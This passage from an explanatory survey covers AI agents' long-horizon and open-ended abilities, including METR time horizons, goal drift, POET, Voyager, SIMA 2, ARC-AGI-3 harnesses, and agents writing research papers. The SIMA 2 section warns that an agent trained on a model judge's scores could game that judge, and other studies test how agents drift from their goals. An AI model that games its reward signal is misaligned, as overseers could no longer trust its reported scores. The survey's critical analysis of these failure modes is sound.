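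Models did worse on tasks where no program can check the result. In one such task, they had to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, which suggests rapid improvement from a low level.

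The figures are also lower for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that runs finished models.

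Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overestimates what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes professionals who are new to the project, and they need longer than someone who already knows the code. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Naam's objection is therefore strong against reading a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a researcher's ordinary work, which METR itself warns against.

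### Do models use their abilities toward the goal?

An agent may fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate these causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it is given.

The researchers gave the model tasks that involve building towers from blocks whose heights it can measure only with some error. They first tested the skills needed for these tasks separately, for example by asking the model just to estimate a block's height. From the results, they calculated how well the model could do on the full task if it used every skill as well as it had in the separate tests, and then compared this with its actual performance.

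Suppose random choices would give a tower of 50 centimetres, full use of the model's skills would give 90, and its actual towers average 80. The model has gained 30 of a possible 40 centimetres over random choices, so its score is 0.75. It may have fallen short because it measured each block repeatedly when measuring was the whole task, but only once when it had a tower to build.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, but more successful models were not always more goal-directed. Prompts that urged the models to try harder had only a moderate effect. The study used short tasks and models from early 2025, so its results don't show how agents trained on long tasks behave.

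### Do agents drift from their goals?

Over a long run, an agent can also gradually stop pursuing its goal. Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave language models a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then pressured them toward competing goals. Every model drifted from its original goal to some degree. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a supporting harness, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

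The researchers found that drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the text as the record got longer. This fits how the models are first trained, since a network that learned to continue text will tend to continue its own record, and after many steps that record is far longer than the sentence that stated the goal. Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models made more mistakes when the record already contained some of their own. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer greatly reduced it.

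*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models, which mostly kept to their goals even under pressure. The researchers then had these models take over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from its goal. Many continued in the wrong direction, although the original goal was still in the prompt. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to that goal.

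## How are agents built for open-ended goals?

Researchers use "open-ended" in three senses. People may give an agent a very wide range of goals, such as any instruction in any video game. The agent may have to choose its own goals. Or its goal may have no fixed end and no agreed test of success, as in "find out something new about language models". By 2026, agents could follow varied instructions in unfamiliar games and work out the aim of a puzzle without being told. They did much worse at research, where nobody can write a test of success in advance.

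### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. The observer watches a system produce a series of *artifacts*, such as designs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

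- *Novelty*: for every t and every later T, there is a still later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T), so something harder to predict is always on the way.
- *Learnability*: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T), so seeing more of the series always helps.

A television that shows a random digit every second fails this test. The observer soon learns that all ten digits are equally likely, and after that no future digit is harder to predict than any other. If the television instead keeps switching to channels with new, unrelated patterns of digits, each switch may surprise the observer. But earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the series is no longer learnable.

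Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended because its training kept producing strategies that surprised professional players, and people who studied its games could improve their results against it. But it was open-ended only within Go. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text is much more general, but it doesn't count as open-ended because an observer who had learned the whole collection would find nothing new in its output.

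Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. An aircraft design may be novel to a mouse, but a mouse can't learn from it. The judgment also depends on how long the observer watches, since a system can look open-ended for a month and then stop producing anything surprising.

### Environments that change with the agent

An agent that trains on one fixed set of tasks has nothing left to learn once it can do them all. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, creates new tasks during training. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and each is paired with its own obstacle course of gaps, stumps and rough ground. The program repeats three steps:

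1. Train each walker on its own course.
2. Make small random changes to some courses, and keep new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
3. Try walkers on each other's courses, and replace the current walker wherever another does better.

Wang and colleagues tested whether walkers could learn the resulting courses by training on them directly. On the hardest courses, these walkers got stuck, while POET's walkers could cross them. Moving between courses helped because a skill learned for one obstacle can be useful elsewhere. For example, one walker had learned to shuffle along flat ground on one knee. It then trained on a course with stumps, where it had to stand up, and walked upright when it returned to the flat ground.

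POET builds its courses from a short list of features, so it must eventually run out of new ones. The second version of XLand, a 3D world from DeepMind, can generate many more tasks, about 25 billion, by combining landscapes with games. The adaptive agent, AdA, trained there in 2023. A program chose tasks by how much AdA was likely to learn from them, so the tasks got harder as it improved.

AdA had to work out hidden rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third, and could remember what it had found in earlier attempts at the same task. DeepMind kept AdA's network weights fixed, measured how much its score rose over a few attempts at tasks it had never seen, and found that it adapted about as quickly as people. But Hughes and colleagues note that new abilities started to level off after about a month of training. A larger network and more tasks both helped AdA generalise further,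 so its limits came at least partly from the size of its network and the number of tasks in XLand.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

In POET and XLand, a program outside the agent selects the tasks. An *autotelic* agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generates its own. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description, which the policy takes as input, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. In hindsight experience replay, people decided what could count as a goal and how to recognise success. An autotelic agent has to supply its own goals and rewards, and ideally also learn how to represent them.

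By contrast, an agent that follows a novelty bonus, as in Montezuma's Revenge, has no description of what it is trying to reach.

An agent that picks goals at random wastes time on those it has mastered and those it can never reach. A common remedy is to choose goals by *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate. CURIOUS, a program that Cédric Colas and others published in 2019, uses the size of the change in either direction, so that the agent also goes back to skills it is losing. Suppose a robot arm chooses at random a fifth of the time, and otherwise in proportion to learning progress:

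| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | Chance of practising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a cube | 98% | 98% | 0 | 5% |
| Push a cube | 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 58% |
| Lift a cube | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 32% |
| Move a cube that is out of reach | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |

Colas and his co-authors measured how well CURIOUS did across all the goals that a simulated arm could reach. Choosing what to practise by learning progress worked better than choosing at random, especially when they added many cubes that the arm could never move. People had still written the list of goal types, so CURIOUS could not invent a new kind of goal.

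### Voyager's library of skills

A language model can suggest goals that nobody has listed. In Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, GPT-4 received the agent's position, possessions and past results and proposed a slightly harder task. It then wrote a short program for the task and revised it after errors. When a separate call to GPT-4 judged the task complete, Voyager stored the program in a library, where later programs could call it. For example, a program for making a stone pickaxe could reuse one for collecting wood. The stored programs were much like options in hierarchical reinforcement learning. GPT-4's weights never changed, so everything Voyager learned was in the library and the record of its progress.

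In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, about 3.3 times as many as the earlier language-model agents that Wang and colleagues tested. When they replaced Voyager's choice of tasks with a random order, the number fell by 93 per cent. Unlike Dreamer 4, Voyager received the game's state as text and could call ready-made commands for walking to a place or mining a block.

### SIMA 2

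An agent that uses only a screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle play any computer game without game-specific commands. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) turned a small Gemini model into such an agent. It receives recent video frames and an instruction, and writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning or talk to the user. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red one.

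Most of SIMA 2's training data came from recordings of people playing. Some players described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out, so the instructions came before the actions. The recordings contained no reasoning, so a larger Gemini model added some to a small set of good examples. SIMA 2 learned to imitate this data and then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that could be checked automatically. The training covered seven commercial games and three research environments.

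In those ten environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, its predecessor from 2024, and came close to experienced human players working under the same time limits, some as short as three seconds. People did better without the limits. SIMA 2 was weakest at combat and gathering resources. Without the training on play, the same small Gemini model succeeded on 3.2 per cent of automatically checked tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0 per cent, so broad knowledge of games was little use without that training. The training also reduced the model's original scores by 15 per cent on a mathematics test and 20 per cent on a science test, a noticeable loss, though the SIMA Team call it minor.

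The team also tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game, neither of which was part of its gameplay training. It beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. People new to these games succeeded on about 19 per cent of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of ASKA tasks at their first attempt. But they stopped being beginners after two or three tasks, learning much faster than SIMA 2 does.

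The test environments least familiar to SIMA 2 were worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive scene from a text description or an image. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research simulators, but it could find its way to named objects in realistic streets and landscapes. These first trials were demonstrations and did not include success rates.

### When a model sets the tasks and marks the results

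SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes a task based on the scene, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. The scoring prompt rewards completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted this prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

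SIMA 2 first practiced on a fixed list of tasks in the game ASKA. A score of 50 counted as success, and it initially reached that on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it reached 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

That last comparison is weaker than it seems, because the scores came from the same Gemini-based judge that supplied the training reward. An agent that had only learned to produce videos the judge scored highly would also have overtaken the human players. Ratings by people not involved in the training would have shown whether the agent actually played better.

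A test in the game ASKA gives better evidence because the result was visible in the game itself. After practising tasks that Gemini proposed, SIMA 2 followed a person's instructions to work through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than it had before the practice. A person chose the goals in this test, and only the skills came from self-directed practice.

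The researchers repeated the process in worlds generated by Genie 3. They let SIMA 2 practise in city scenes, where its scores often rose by 25 points or more, and then tested it in natural ones. It also improved on most of those tasks, again as scored by Gemini. A world generator could remove the fixed supply of environments that limited POET and XLand, but so far the tasks in these worlds mostly consist of walking to an object. SIMA 2 also has a short memory and struggles with long tasks.

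### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing instructions

SIMA 2 receives its goal in words, but an agent playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, has to discover the goal itself. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells, can take a few actions, and gets no instructions. It has to find out what each action does, guess what completes a level, and then plan how to complete it. Members of the public can solve every game. The score depends on the levels an agent completes and on how few actions it needs compared with people.

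When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which researchers had hand-written special software, called a harness, but 0 on an unfamiliar game.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one general-purpose harness and 99.9 per cent with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two retain different information between moves. With the *Standard* harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compact the record, instead of dropping it, when the conversation gets too long.

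| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping the record of the game. An agent that has to discover the rules by experiment does much worse if it forgets what it has tried. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described this effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Once Sol could retain its reasoning and compact its record, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the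 first level on the official harness.

Astra's 62.7 per cent is the figure to compare with other models' scores on the standard harness, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, while its 99.9 per cent is a better guide to what a user could get from Astra. The adapter contains no advice about any particular game, unlike the hand-written harness in the Opus test. No later model appears to have beaten either score by early October 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho at 100 per cent, but that score is for the public demonstration games, which Tycho's builders could study beforehand.

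Running in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in its own compact code, and these notes amount to a written world model.

The games still have fixed rules and a definite end. Astra had to work out a goal that the designers had chosen, and the game confirmed each completed level. ARC Prize therefore doesn't treat the result as evidence about open-ended work in the real world.

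### Research without an answer key

Research questions have no fixed end point. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives an unfamiliar kind of data. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

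Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and graphics processors for experiments. Both handled the engineering, repairing faulty machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers, though people had to fix one bug in the harness and ask for a more readable draft. Most colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The researchers who wrote the original papers found the agents' early ideas sensible and similar to their own first attempts.

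They nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and moved on to less interesting ideas. The agent working on tables gave up all six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

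A separate copy of the model repeatedly reviewed both agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. This agent did better at finding a dataset with real changes in it, but otherwise failed in similar ways. It also made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all of it in just over two days.

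Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit something, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the researchers who led the study acknowledge that they were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, but they published the reviews and, where they could, the logs. Newer models might do better. Still, it is hard to blame the low scores on strict reviewing alone, because the AI reviewer also rejected the papers.

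### Can agents learn this from experience?

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can't take agents much further, because human data doesn't contain discoveries people haven't made yet. They want agents to learn continually from long streams of their own actions, with rewards based on the measurable consequences of those actions rather than a person's opinion of a proposed action. One of their examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to identify the correct ones.

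Hughes and colleagues also argue that published research rarely records how an idea developed, so training on it gives a model few examples of someone abandoning a failed approach and starting again. This fits the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed, although their study didn't test what caused them.

The agents in this section only partly support the argument. SIMA 2 improved through its own practice, but it started from human play, and an untrained Gemini model could hardly act in games. Astra's success with the adapter shows how useful it is to remember experience within one game, but its weights didn't change, so this isn't the continual learning that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

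Their proposal also needs a reward, and research has no equivalent of the proof checker. The AI reviewers correctly rejected two papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. Before using such reviews to train an agent, researchers would have to show that the reviewer can also recognise a good paper.
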